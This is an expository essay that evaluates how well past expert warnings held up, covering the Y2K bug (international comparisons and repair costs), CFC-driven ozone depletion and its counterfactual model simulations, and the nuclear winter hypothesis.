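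Spending figures show that Italy did a good deal of repair work. In 1999 it spent about $97 for each telephone line, a rough stand-in for the number of computers, against $195 in the United States. The gap in total spending was probably wider, because most American work came earlier, when Italy had barely begun. IDC estimated that the United States spent $134 billion in all, only $34 billion of it in 1999. But Italy's later spending bought more repairs per dollar, so these figures don't show how much less work Italy did.

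The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* argues that those who prepared protected those who didn't, because patches were shared. This is convincing for standard software and for equipment whose manufacturer had already corrected it. It is less convincing for programs written for a single company, or for a shop that changed nothing, since in 1999 somebody normally had to install a patch. Quiggin also asked why Australia should not have waited too, if waiting worked so well. Somebody had to go first, or there would have been no tools to borrow. That justifies the early work on tools and tests, but not checking microwave ovens for date faults, which Quiggin recalls officials recommending.

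Many countries set their computers' clocks back. The calendar for 1972 matches that for 2000, including the leap day, and a machine set to 1972 will not reach the year 00 for another 28 years. The Senate committee wrote that most repairs outside the United States were of this temporary kind. Where people did this, we cannot tell from the lack of trouble at the new year whether the fault was harmless. But a rollback costs almost nothing, so it supports Quiggin's view that a cheap response was often enough. It would not have suited a bank, which has to exchange true dates with other banks.

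The committee's point about emergency plans supports Quiggin's argument even more. Countries that had run out of time put extra staff on duty and switched some equipment to manual control so that they could deal with faults as they appeared, which is very close to a policy of fixing on failure.

### Faults nobody reported

The committee also believed that many faults went unreported. On the official international website, 32 countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, listed no incidents, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. Peter de Jager, the Canadian programmer whose 1993 article "Doomsday 2000" helped raise the alarm, told Columbia Engineering that a bank with a fault would never have called a newspaper, for fear of a run on its deposits.

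They were surely right about small faults. A government can't hide a regional blackout or a closed airport, though, so unreported faults could support the claim that errors were common, but not the claim that they would have been disastrous.

In the most troubling failure, a computer system used by nine English hospitals began to miscalculate pregnant women's ages in January 2000, after working correctly for a decade. As a result, more than 150 women received wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome, and some at high risk were told that they needed no further tests. The error was discovered only when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of affected babies. Fix on failure works only if someone notices the failure, and a plausible wrong number, unlike a jammed ticket machine, can go unnoticed and do harm for months. Under Quiggin's rule of repairing only systems that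 must run without interruption, this system would not have been repaired.

### What the comparison can show

The cases of Italy, South Korea and the small firms don't show what would have happened to a large bank, airline or tax office that didn't repair its old programs. Italy concentrated its repairs on critical systems, and small firms mostly used newer personal computers and relied on banks and power companies that had repaired their own systems.

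According to Michigan Public (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration put its roughly 23 million lines of air traffic control software through stress tests and mock emergencies. Wind-shear warning systems at six large American airports still failed at the changeover, and specialists took a little over two hours to restart them. We can't tell from such a well-prepared system how an unprepared one would have behaved.

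So the calm in Italy is strong evidence that the extra work other rich countries did on less important systems was unnecessary, but weak evidence that the most important systems were not in danger. Quiggin makes this distinction more carefully than some of his readers do, since he always recommended vigorous repairs where a failure would be intolerable.

A fair comparison would have needed a record, made before 1 January 2000, of what each organisation had and had not repaired. It would have matched organisations that prepared with organisations that did not but used similar computers for similar work. Outside observers would have counted faults the same way in both groups, including faults that staff fixed within the hour. For a stronger test, governments could have chosen some unimportant office systems at random and left them unrepaired.

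Organisations could also have measured the effect of repairs more cheaply by keeping a copy of their old software, running it on a separate machine with the clock set forward, and recording what broke. This would have shown directly what the repairs had prevented in each system, but not whether failures would have spread from one system to another. Chrysler did something similar incidentally, as a result of good planning, but companies seldom published such results, partly because they feared lawsuits.

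After the date passed, hardly anyone showed interest in examining what had happened. The Senate committee disbanded on 29 February 2000, and the international centre was due to close the next day. Australia's official account of its programme, which had cost an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars, ran to 17 pages and did not compare costs with benefits. Academics showed little interest either. In *Y2k*, written seven months after the changeover, the Austrian social scientist Karl Müller (2017) argued that no single discipline had regarded the problem as its own beforehand, and that the lack of damage made a study seem pointless afterwards. Most of the data on countries' readiness had come from bodies outside science, and its rankings of the countries at risk were poor.

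Writers returned to the question on the twenty-fifth anniversary but offered no new measurements. The historian Heather Cox-Richardson (2025), in *No, the Earth Did Not Stand Still January 1, 2000*, credited programmers with the quiet night. In *Y2K*, a blog post for the same anniversary, Quiggin wrote that hardly anyone had changed their mind and that there was still no serious evaluation. Replying to programmers in the comments, he agreed that the repair effort had succeeded for large organisations with systems that needed correct dates, but complained that the same approach had wasted a great deal of other people's time and money.

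### The bill, and who would have taken the blame

Nobody knows what the repairs cost. The Senate committee collected these estimates:

| Source of estimate | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Management and Budget | US federal government | $8.34 billion |
| Commerce Department | US government and business | about $100 billion |
| IDC | United States | $134 billion |
| Gartner | United States | $150–225 billion |
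| IDC | World | $320 billion |
| A *Newsweek* journalist | World | $500 billion |

IDC estimated that $70 billion of the world's spending on the problem was unnecessary, a little over a fifth of its estimate of the total. Quiggin thought most of the spending was unnecessary. Some of the money bought useful things, such as newer equipment and many companies' first full list of their own software. But repairs also did damage. A faulty fix stopped the Pentagon from processing satellite intelligence for two and a half hours on the night of the changeover.

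Quiggin argues that managers overspent because they risked blame only for doing too little. Suppose a repair costs $1 million and removes a 2% chance of a $10 million loss. The repair saves the company $200,000 on average, less than it costs, so the company should wait. But a manager who waits gets little credit if nothing breaks, and may lose her job if something does. If she pays for the repair and nothing breaks, she can say that it worked, and nobody will be able to prove that it was unnecessary.

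The threat of lawsuits made this worse. Jurors could easily understand the fault, everyone had heard of it, and a complete repair was possible, so a company that had knowingly skipped the repair would have had a poor defence. Quiggin believed that only English-speaking countries panicked, and he explained this by their legal systems' heavy reliance on such suits.

The spending figures do not fit that part of his explanation very well. Among 50 countries, Sweden spent the most for its number of computers, and some analysts believed that Denmark and the Netherlands had spent as much per person as the United States. But people can fear blame even when they don't expect lawsuits. By 1997, Thomas recalls, most British audit firms had told clients that they might not approve the accounts of a company whose essential systems had no Year 2000 certificate, and directors did not want to have to explain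 that to shareholders.

The main witnesses also had reputations at stake. Thomas had led the international Year 2000 practice at the consulting firm Deloitte, which sold repairs, although he readily admits that suppliers and consultants exaggerated the threat. Quiggin had published sceptical newspaper articles in 1999, including one titled "Panic merchants owe us a bottle". The Senate committee was judging a campaign it had helped to lead. Anderson is the most persuasive of them because he published findings that made his own earlier worries look excessive. He had helped to raise the alarm inside the British government and had bought a country house with a well and a wood stove, partly because of the Year 2000 problem.

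Thomas and Quiggin also agreed more than one might expect. Thomas told Columbia Engineering that by late 1999 he was fairly confident because failures were not mounting as the date approached, and Quiggin was drawing the same conclusion from the same evidence. Thomas still filled his baths with water, to avoid the embarrassment of being a Year 2000 expert whose family ran out.

### Judging the warning

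Two-digit years did make programs fail, and engineers demonstrated this many times before 2000. The fault was rare and usually harmless in embedded chips, and the feared cascade of failures never started. Thomas himself concluded that systems were less tightly connected than people had thought.

Specialists overestimated the danger to small firms, ordinary equipment and, above all, countries that had started preparing late. They were probably right that neglecting the old programs of banks, insurers and government departments would have been very costly, but no large institution neglected its programs, so the evidence for this comes from tests rather than actual outcomes.

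The Year 2000 warning gave an exact date, which none of the other warnings could. But some failures came years earlier, when cards and contracts first had end dates after 1999, and the screening error continued to cause harm long after 1 January 2000.

Repairing critical systems and the early work on tools that everyone later used were worth the cost, but much of the other spending was wasted. By the middle of 1999 there was enough evidence to stop checking trivial equipment, but the people who could have stopped it had little to gain by doing so. The wasted share may have been anywhere from a fifth, which was IDC's estimate, to well over half. The organisations that could have narrowed that range ended their work within weeks of the date change.

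## Modelling what would have happened without action: the ozone layer

Quiggin could compare Italy with the United States because each country had its own computers, but the whole world shares one ozone layer. When governments cut chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) after Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland's warning, the cuts affected every country, leaving none for comparison. To find out what the cuts prevented, scientists have had to simulate the atmosphere without them. How far the simulation can be trusted depends a great deal on the chemistry in it.

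### How one chlorine atom destroys many ozone molecules

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule (O₃) instead of the usual two (O₂). CFCs contain chlorine, fluorine and carbon, and almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. This stability made them safe to use in kitchens, but it also let them accumulate in the air. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found CFC-11, one of the most common CFCs, in the air all the way from Britain to Antarctica. The amount in the air roughly matched all that industry had ever released. Rowland and Molina, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, wanted to know where it would end up.

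They worked out that CFCs would survive for 40 to 150 years, long enough to drift above most of the ozone. Ultraviolet light is strong enough there to knock a chlorine atom off the molecule:

CFCl₃ + ultraviolet light → CFCl₂ + Cl

The free chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone and becomes chlorine monoxide (ClO). The chlorine monoxide then meets a loose oxygen atom and gives up its own:

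Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Each cycle removes an ozone molecule and a loose oxygen atom that might have formed a new one, and leaves the chlorine atom free to start again. The chlorine stops destroying ozone only when it reacts with something else, usually methane, which turns it into hydrogen chloride (HCl). Chlorine monoxide can also combine with nitrogen dioxide to form chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂). Both products are harmless to ozone, but other reactions can release their chlorine, so the same atom may destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules before it sinks to the lower atmosphere and rain washes it out. This is how industry, which released less than a million tonnes of the two main CFCs a year, could threaten an ozone layer of about three billion tonnes.

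### Forecasts that kept moving

The US National Academy of Sciences reviewed the theory repeatedly. Its panels estimated how much of the world's ozone would eventually disappear if companies kept releasing CFCs at about the then-current rate. The full loss would take around a century.

| Academy report | Eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|
| 1976 | about 7% (range 2–20%) |
| 1979 | 16.5% |
| 1982 | 5–9% |
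| 1984 | 2–4% |

Forecasts of ozone loss changed because chemists were still measuring reaction rates. In 1977 two American researchers found that a reaction producing hydroxyl, a fragment of a water molecule, was far faster than anyone had assumed. Hydroxyl frees chlorine from hydrogen chloride, so the forecast loss more than doubled. Later measurements showed that other reactions removed hydroxyl faster than expected, so the forecast fell again.

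Every report predicted ozone loss, and all the later estimates fell within the 1976 panel's range. But in 1984, someone who followed only the headline figures could reasonably have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

### The hole that nobody forecast

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey published measurements from Halley Bay, where the Survey had recorded ozone since the 1950s. Scientists measure the ozone overhead in Dobson units, and 100 units would make a layer one millimetre thick at ground-level pressure. The October average at Halley Bay had fallen from about 300 units in the 1960s to below 200 by 1984. A NASA satellite had also recorded very low values, but the processing software had flagged them as probable errors.

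The Academy's panels had expected a global ozone loss of a few per cent over a century, with the largest losses about 40 kilometres up. Over Antarctica, more than a third of the ozone was disappearing every spring, mostly below 25 kilometres, and nearly all of this change had happened within a decade. The reactions in the models could not explain the Antarctic loss because they need free oxygen atoms, which are scarce at that height in the weak polar sunlight.

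In 1986 Susan Solomon, Rolando Garcia, Rowland and Donald Wuebbles proposed that the missing chemistry took place on clouds. In winter a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex isolates the air over Antarctica. When that air cools below about −78°C, nitric acid and water freeze into thin clouds, and the two harmless chlorine compounds react on the surface of the particles:

HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

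The nitric acid stays in the particles, which leaves less nitrogen dioxide to lock the chlorine up again. When the sun returns in spring, it splits the chlorine gas (Cl₂) into atoms. Luisa Molina and Mario Molina then found a cycle that could destroy ozone without loose oxygen:

ClO + ClO → Cl₂O₂

Cl₂O₂ + sunlight → 2Cl + O₂

2Cl + 2O₃ → 2ClO + 2O₂

Two ozone molecules become three of ordinary oxygen, and the chlorine monoxide is ready to go round again.

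Scientists had rival explanations for the ozone loss. Some thought that an active sun had filled the polar air with nitrogen compounds that destroy ozone, and others thought that winds were lifting ozone-poor air from below. Solomon led an expedition to Antarctica in 1986 that found very little nitrogen dioxide, which counted against the solar explanation.

In August and September 1987 NASA flew a converted spy plane from southern Chile into the vortex at a height of about 18 kilometres. It carried an instrument that James Anderson, a Harvard chemist, had built to measure chlorine monoxide. On 23 August the instrument measured chlorine monoxide at more than a hundred times its normal level inside the vortex, while ozone was still close to normal. By 16 September ozone in the same region had fallen steeply, and it dropped wherever chlorine monoxide rose, even over a short stretch of the flight.

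Chlorine monoxide rose before ozone fell, which makes it much less likely that the two varied together only because both change at the edge of the vortex. There was also enough chlorine monoxide to account for most of the rate of ozone loss. Other instruments on the plane showed that the air had been sinking over the winter, which ruled out the idea that winds had lifted it from below.

### The industry's objections and the treaty

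CFC manufacturers had objected from the start that the theory was unproven. This was fair in 1974, when nobody had yet detected chlorine monoxide in the stratosphere or measured any loss of ozone. DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health. Anderson found chlorine monoxide with a balloon instrument in 1976, but the ozone loss took longer to detect because ozone varies naturally by several per cent.

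The manufacturers tended to leave out that CFCs last for decades, so if countries waited for a visible loss of ozone, the damage would continue long after everyone agreed to stop using the chemicals. Nobody can remove CFCs from the stratosphere, whereas Thomas and his colleagues could repair a failed program in an afternoon.

Critics also pointed out that volcanoes and sea salt put far more chlorine into the air than industry did, but most of that chlorine dissolves in water and falls as rain before it reaches the stratosphere. Satellites later found hydrogen fluoride in the stratosphere too, increasing along with the chlorine. Hydrogen fluoride has almost no natural source at that height and is what the fluorine in CFCs should turn into.

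The United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway banned most CFC spray cans in the late 1970s. World production of CFCs fell for some years, then rose again as companies found other uses for them. In 1986 DuPont accepted the need for international limits, partly because it expected American rules anyway and wanted its foreign competitors to face the same ones.

Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, the same day as the flight that produced the mirror-image measurements. Those measurements therefore came too late to inform the treaty, which was based on forecasts of slow global ozone loss. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the delegates had left the Antarctic hole out of the discussion because nobody yet knew its cause.

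The original treaty required rich countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. In March 1988 a large panel of scientists reported that ozone had also fallen over the northern mid-latitudes, by 1.7 to 3% since 1969, and DuPont announced within days that it would stop making CFCs. In London in 1990, governments agreed to end CFC production and set up a fund to help poorer countries. In Copenhagen in 1992, they brought the rich countries' deadline forward to 1996. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, now puts the phase-out of ozone-depleting substances at 99.5%.

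Tightening the ozone treaty after 1987 mattered as much as signing it. In 1996 Harry Slaper and colleagues in the Netherlands estimated skin cancer rates in the United States and north-western Europe under different rules. With no treaty, rates would quadruple by 2100. Under the 1987 terms they would double, and under the later Copenhagen terms the increase would peak at about 10% around the middle of the 21st century.

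### Simulating the world avoided

The best-known attempt to calculate what would have happened without action is *What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009), by researchers at NASA and several other institutions. They used a model that divides the atmosphere into boxes of 2 degrees of latitude by 2.5 degrees of longitude, stacked in 55 layers up to 80 kilometres. It moves 35 gases between the boxes and calculates their reactions, including those on polar clouds. It also calculates how chemistry, sunlight and wind affect one another, which matters because ozone warms the stratosphere by absorbing sunlight. Losing ozone changes the temperature and winds, which in turn change how much ozone survives.

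The team ran the model with four scenarios for chlorine levels. The first used the levels measured in the past, and the second used the levels expected under the treaty. The third kept chlorine at its 1960 level. The fourth, called the "world avoided", assumed that nobody had warned about CFCs and that production of ozone-depleting chemicals grew by 3% a year from 1974.

In the modelled world without action, 17% of global ozone is lost by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. A hole opens over the Arctic, and the Antarctic hole lasts all year. Shortly before 2040, the global average drops below 220 Dobson units, the level scientists use to mark the edge of the Antarctic hole.

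In the model, ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics also collapses to almost nothing in about six years during the 2050s, which the team had not expected. Air there rises faster and cools until particles in it begin to release chlorine, much as polar clouds do. The loss of ozone cools the air further, which speeds up the loss.

The team calculated ultraviolet light at the ground for a cloudless July noon in the northern mid-latitudes, where many people live. The UV index, which measures the sun's power to burn skin, would pass 30 by 2065. Forecasters call 11 extreme. Fair skin would redden in about five minutes instead of about 15. DNA-damaging ultraviolet light would increase by about 550% between 1980 and 2065.

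Two earlier groups had tried something similar. In 1996 Michael Prather and colleagues used a simpler model and stopped it when global ozone loss reached 10%, because it could not calculate how winds would respond to larger losses. In 2008 Olaf Morgenstern and colleagues used a three-dimensional model to simulate a single fixed chlorine level of 9 parts per billion.

| Simulation | Assumed growth per year | When the stratosphere has 9 parts per billion of chlorine | Ozone loss |
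|---|---|---|---|
| Prather and colleagues | 5–7% | about 2002 | 10% globally by 1999 |
| Morgenstern and colleagues | none (fixed level) | about 2030, by their estimate | over 20% near the poles |
| Newman and colleagues | 3% | about 2019 | 17% globally by 2020 |

In both Prather's run and the 2009 run, roughly this much chlorine destroys between a tenth and a fifth of the world's ozone. The dates of that loss differ by about twenty years, almost entirely because the runs used different assumptions about growth.

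Later model runs have supported the main result. In 2012 Garcia and colleagues used a different model, joined to a simulated ocean, and also found that the ozone layer would have collapsed worldwide around the middle of the century without the treaty. Reactions on particles sped up the collapse in their model, but the collapse happened even when those reactions were left out. In 2015 Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues used the actual weather of recent years to model what the treaty had already achieved. They found that without it, a deep ozone hole would have formed over the Arctic in the unusually cold winter of 2010–11.

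### Can specialists' own model vindicate them?

A sceptic can fairly object that the scientists who gave the warning also built the model used to show they were right. If they misunderstood the atmosphere in 1974, they might have built the same misunderstanding into the model.

But researchers have tested much of the model in ways it could have failed. Chemists measured the reaction rates in laboratories. Given past CFC levels, the model reproduced the observed ozone fairly well, including the almost total loss that balloons had measured at the centre of the Antarctic hole by 2000. In the model, chlorine in the upper stratosphere peaked at 3.4 parts per billion and then fell by 0.8% a year. Satellites measured about 3.6 parts per billion in 2006 and the same rate of decline. The model was also known to make total ozone slightly too high and the Antarctic vortex too cold and too long-lived.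 A separate two-dimensional model, with different chemistry and winds, gave similar losses after 2000.

These tests cover only the amounts of chlorine that the real atmosphere has contained. On a scale that combines chlorine with bromine, which also destroys ozone, the real peak was about 4.3 parts per billion. The simulated world reaches 11.5 by 2020 and 29.6 by 2050, nearly seven times the real peak. The 17% loss is therefore a moderate extrapolation from observed conditions, while the 67% loss and the tropical collapse are much larger ones. Newman and colleagues also point out that faster circulation and stronger ultraviolet light would have broken down some of the chemicals sooner, an effect their model does not include.

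The simulation's weakest assumption is that CFC production would have grown by 3% a year. That is far below the 12–17% of the years before 1974, but over 91 years it multiplies production almost fifteenfold. Half that rate would multiply it almost fourfold. The team knew that nobody could say how much CFC the world would have used. Ozone in their model fell roughly in proportion to chlorine, so slower growth would mostly have postponed the damage. A reader who expects slower growth can use the ozone loss from an earlier year of the simulation.

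It is harder to believe that governments would have ignored a hole over Antarctica, then another over the Arctic, and eventually sunburn after five minutes outside, as the scenario assumes. Farman's team would probably have found the Antarctic hole in the 1980s even if Molina and Rowland had never published, though scientists would then have had to work out the cause from the beginning. In a more realistic alternative, the world acts ten or twenty years later than it did. The simulation is a good guide to what CFCs could do, but it overstates how much difference the 1974 warning made.

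### Tests in the real atmosphere

Since the treaty took effect, the atmosphere has provided checks that owe less to any assumption about growth.

In 2018 Stephen Montzka, an American government scientist, and his colleagues reported that CFC-11 in the air was falling only about half as fast as it had been before 2012. They estimated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year. Countries had reported almost no production since 2010, so somebody had to be making it secretly, in breach of the Montreal Protocol. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, where investigators found factories using the gas to make insulating foam because it was cheap. The authorities cracked down, and emissions had dropped back by 2019.

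Some foam makers still preferred CFC-11 more than fifteen years after rich countries had given it up, even though using it was illegal. This suggests that demand for CFCs would have lasted without regulation, even as better products came along, but it isn't evidence that demand would have grown by 3% a year.

A second check is whether ozone is returning in the way the theory predicts. The size of the hole varies so much with the weather that a few years with a smaller hole are weak evidence of recovery. In *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025) therefore used simulations to work out at which heights and in which months ozone should increase as chlorine declines, and how much it would vary by chance. They compared this pattern, or "fingerprint", with satellite measurements since 2005. By 2018 the match was strong enough for the team to rule out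 natural variation with 95% confidence. Warmer weather or a lucky run of winters could also have shrunk the hole, but would probably not have produced the same pattern.

The pattern is better evidence than the size of the hole, which can change sharply from one year to the next. The UN's weather agency, WMO (2026), reported in September that the 2025 hole was among the five or so weakest since 1992. The ozone deficit over the Antarctic peaked at 36.7 million tons that year, compared with an average peak of 50.1 million tons between 1990 and 2010. Less than two months after that report, NOAA (2026), the American atmospheric agency, announced that the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. It covered an average of 9.6 million square miles at the height of the season, more than twice the area of the United States.

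Chlorine levels over Antarctica hardly change from year to year, so weather must explain nearly all the difference. *State of the Climate in 2025* (2026) likewise attributes most short-term variation in ozone to the movement of air. In August and September 2026 the atmospheric waves that usually disturb the polar vortex were weak, which left a larger area cold enough for the clouds to form. Paul Newman, who led the 2009 study, told NOAA that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if chemical levels had been the same as in 2000. Ozone inside the hole also stayed above the lowest levels of earlier decades.

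Suzanne Paulson of the University of California, Los Angeles, quoted in Kovac's *The hole in the ozone layer is healing*, thinks that healing has been slower than predicted and that for the most part there have been no major improvements. She is right that the hole has shrunk little, but the decline in ozone-depleting chemicals is clearer. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, their level over Antarctica has fallen since 2000 by about a third of the amount needed to return to where it was before the hole appeared. Because about two-thirds of the excess remains, a cold spring can still produce a very large hole.

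The official scientific assessment of 2022 expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. Those dates may be too early. The treaty lets factories use ozone-depleting chemicals as ingredients for other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would leak. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) puts the leakage at 3.6% and estimates that it could delay recovery in the mid-latitudes by about seven years. The next assessment's executive summary came out in 2026, ahead of the full report. According to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), the assessment also considers how ozone would be affected if people deliberately put particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet, which would give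 chlorine more surfaces to react on.

### Scoring the ozone warning

Molina and Rowland correctly described how chlorine from CFCs destroys ozone. Measurements from the 1987 flights showed that it was also destroying ozone over Antarctica, through a closely related mechanism they had not foreseen.

The specialists underestimated the scale of the damage. Global ozone fell to about 5% below its earlier level in the early 1990s, partly because of the eruption of Mount Pinatubo. That fall was broadly in line with the Academy's forecasts, but none of the four reports predicted the ozone hole, which was by far the worst effect. Manufacturers cited uncertainty as a reason to wait, but in this case the danger was greater than the official estimates.

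The panels also underestimated how quickly ozone would be lost. They expected a gradual loss over a century, but the hole was already forming while they wrote. The warning still came early enough to be useful as advice, eleven years before anyone reported the damage.

The phase-out was very probably worth its cost. A 1997 study for the Canadian government put the worldwide cost up to 2060 at $235 billion and the benefits to fisheries, farming and materials at $459 billion. The benefits figure excludes the value of avoiding an estimated 333,500 deaths from skin cancer. It also depends on forecasts of an unregulated world, and it is uncertain how fast CFC use would have grown. The effect on the climate is left out too. CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, and Newman and colleagues cite a calculation that with continued growth of 3 to 7% a year they would have added 0.8 to 1.6 watts of heating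 per square metre by 2010. The upper figure is nearly as much as carbon dioxide had added since the industrial revolution. Some of the substitutes, the hydrofluorocarbons, are also strong greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments amended the treaty to reduce those as well.

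## Judging a warning whose condition was never met: nuclear winter

Newman and colleagues could test their ozone model against the real atmosphere because companies had released CFCs. The nuclear winter warning depends on a war that has not happened, so the lack of global cooling since 1983 is no evidence either way. An assessor can still check each step of the warning separately.

### The chain from targets to harvests

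Nuclear weapons set cities on fire. Part of the fuel becomes soot, the black carbon particles in smoke. The heat of the fires carries some of the soot into the stratosphere, where no rain can wash it out. It stays there for years and absorbs sunlight, so the ground cools and harvests fail.

The table gives published figures for each step. The harvest figures come from a 2022 study in *Nature Food* led by Lili Xia of Rutgers University. The rest come from the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested.

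| Step | Published figures |
|---|---|
| Targets | from 100 small bombs to 25,100 warheads |
| Fuel | 14–21 kg per square metre across American cities |
| Soot per kg of fuel burned | 0.5 g in forests, about 8 g in buildings; one war study assumed 20 g |
| Share of smoke lifted into the stratosphere | about a quarter in one large wildfire, very uncertain |
| Time for soot aloft to fall to about a third | 2–3 years in one model, 8 in another |
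| Sunlight lost at the ground | 2.7 watts per square metre for each million tonnes aloft |
| Peak global cooling | about 0.27°C for each million tonnes, for small amounts |
| Crop calories lost | 7% after a small war, about 90% after the largest |

Errors in the early steps multiply. If the fuel burned, the soot produced per kilogram of fuel and the share of soot lifted into the stratosphere are each half of what a study assumed, only an eighth as much soot gets there.

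The light-blocking step is the easiest to work out by hand. Sunlight passing straight down through a layer of soot weakens exponentially. The fraction that gets through is e^(−*kM*/*A*), where *M* is the mass of soot, *A* is the area it covers, and *k* is the area of light each gram absorbs. In a 2006 review of measurements, Tami Bond and Robert Bergstrom put *k* at about 7.5 square metres per gram for fresh soot. This example uses a more cautious 5.5.

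If 150 million tonnes of soot spread evenly over the Earth's surface, which is about 510 trillion square metres, each square metre would have 0.29 grams above it. Multiplying by 5.5 gives 1.6, and e^(−1.6) is about 0.2, so roughly 20% of direct sunlight would reach the ground. With 5 million tonnes, about 95% would. Using 7.5 instead of 5.5 would lower these figures to 11% and 93%.

This simple calculation agrees fairly well with full climate models. It implies that one million tonnes of soot removes about 1.1% of sunlight, or 2 watts of the 184 that reach an average square metre of ground. The models give 2.7 watts, mainly because the sun is seldom overhead and slanting light passes through more soot. Physicists understand this step well, and the arguments are about how much soot would be in the atmosphere.

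### How the estimates changed

In 1982 the Swedish Academy's journal *Ambio* published a special issue on nuclear war. In it, the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks estimated that burning forests would spread 200 to 400 million tonnes of smoke particles over half the Northern Hemisphere and cut noon sunlight in summer by a factor of between 2 and 150. They did not calculate how far temperatures would fall.

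In *Science* in December 1983, Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan calculated how smoke from a nuclear war, including smoke from burning cities, would affect temperatures. In their main scenario, explosions equal to 5,000 million tonnes of TNT produced about 225 million tonnes of smoke. Temperatures in the middle of the northern continents fell by about 35°C in the model, to −23°C. Attacking cities with less than 1% of the world's nuclear firepower gave nearly the same result, because cities contain so much flammable material.

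Their model was a single column of air with no winds, seasons or ocean. They estimated that the ocean's warmth would reduce the cooling on land by about 30%. Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, of the National Center for Atmospheric Research, then used a three-dimensional model in which winds brought heat from the oceans and rain removed some of the smoke. This model produced summer cooling of roughly 10°C, and in 1986 they wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the original apocalyptic conclusions now had a "vanishingly low level of probability". People began to talk of a "nuclear autumn". Thompson and Schneider did not think the danger was small, because a few degrees of cooling in the growing season can ruin a rice or wheat crop.

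Most researchers then left the subject until 2007, when Alan Robock of Rutgers, with Toon, Turco and others, applied modern climate models to it. They first modelled a war in which India and Pakistan each exploded 50 Hiroshima-sized bombs, assuming that the fires put 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. In the simulation, the world cooled by an average of 1.25°C and had about 10% less rain and snow, and the effects lasted roughly ten years. With 150 million tonnes of soot, from a war between the United States and Russia, the average cooling was 7 to 8°C.

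In these results, the sudden drop in temperature was smaller than the one predicted in 1983, but the cold lasted much longer. The early models could not show this long cold because they either ran for only a few weeks or months or did not extend high enough into the atmosphere. In the newer models, sunlight heats the soot, and the warmed air rises and carries the soot so high that it takes years to come down.

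Xia's team, which included Robock and Toon, fed the cooling into models of crops and fisheries and estimated how many people the remaining food could not support.

| Soot | War assumed | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | India–Pakistan, 100 weapons of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 million tonnes | India–Pakistan, 250 weapons of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
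| 47 million tonnes | India–Pakistan, 500 weapons of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 million tonnes | US–Russia, 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The last column shows how many people would die under a set of assumptions, rather than an ordinary forecast of deaths. The team assumed that international trade in food stops, that farmers don't switch to hardier crops, and that each country gives some of its people just enough to live on and the rest nothing. On the other hand, the model leaves out the loss of fuel, fertiliser and public order, and the damage from extra ultraviolet light. After a small war, people could make up much of the shortfall by eating grain now fed to animals, but after the largest one there would be too little grain for this to help much.

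### Fires that tested the theory

In January 1991, with war in the Gulf about to begin, Sagan and Turco warned that if Iraq set fire to Kuwait's oil wells, the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt farming across much of South Asia. Sagan compared the possible effect to that of the 1815 eruption of Tambora, which led to a "year without a summer".

Retreating Iraqi troops set more than 600 Kuwaiti oil wells on fire in 1991, and crews did not cap the last until November. It was dark at noon under the smoke, and temperatures around the Gulf fell by several degrees. But the smoke mostly stayed below about 6 kilometres, where rain and settling soon removed it, and Asian harvests were unharmed. Sagan later included his forecast of damage to those harvests in a published list of his mistakes.

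Defenders of the theory point out that the oil wells burned as hundreds of separate small fires, whereas a burning city can form a firestorm, a single fire so intense that it sucks in air from all sides and drives it up in one huge column. This physical difference is real, but Sagan and Turco knew how oil wells are laid out when they made the forecast, and they still thought the smoke might reach the upper atmosphere. Their failure is a good reason to put less trust in their judgement about how high smoke will rise, but it has no bearing on what soot does once it reaches the upper atmosphere.

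The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in June 1991 tested the cooling step. James Hansen's group at NASA forecast that the volcano's particles would cool the world by about half a degree, and they did. Volcanic particles reflect sunlight while soot absorbs it, but both reduce the light that reaches the ground.

Large wildfires have since shown that smoke can lift itself. In August 2017, fires in British Columbia sent smoke to about 12 kilometres, and within two months it had climbed to 23 kilometres. A team that included Toon and Robock reported this in *Science* in 2019 and rightly presented it as support for their theory. They also found that the smoke disappeared about 40% faster than their model predicted when the model left out chemical reactions that break down the smoke's organic part.

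The Australian fires of 2019–20 put roughly a million tonnes of smoke into the stratosphere, though estimates range from 0.4 to 2.1 million. The National Academies committee compared this amount with satellite estimates of all the smoke the fires had produced and found that about 28% had reached the stratosphere, with a margin of error almost as large as the figure. Some of the smoke rose above 30 kilometres, but most stayed below about 22.

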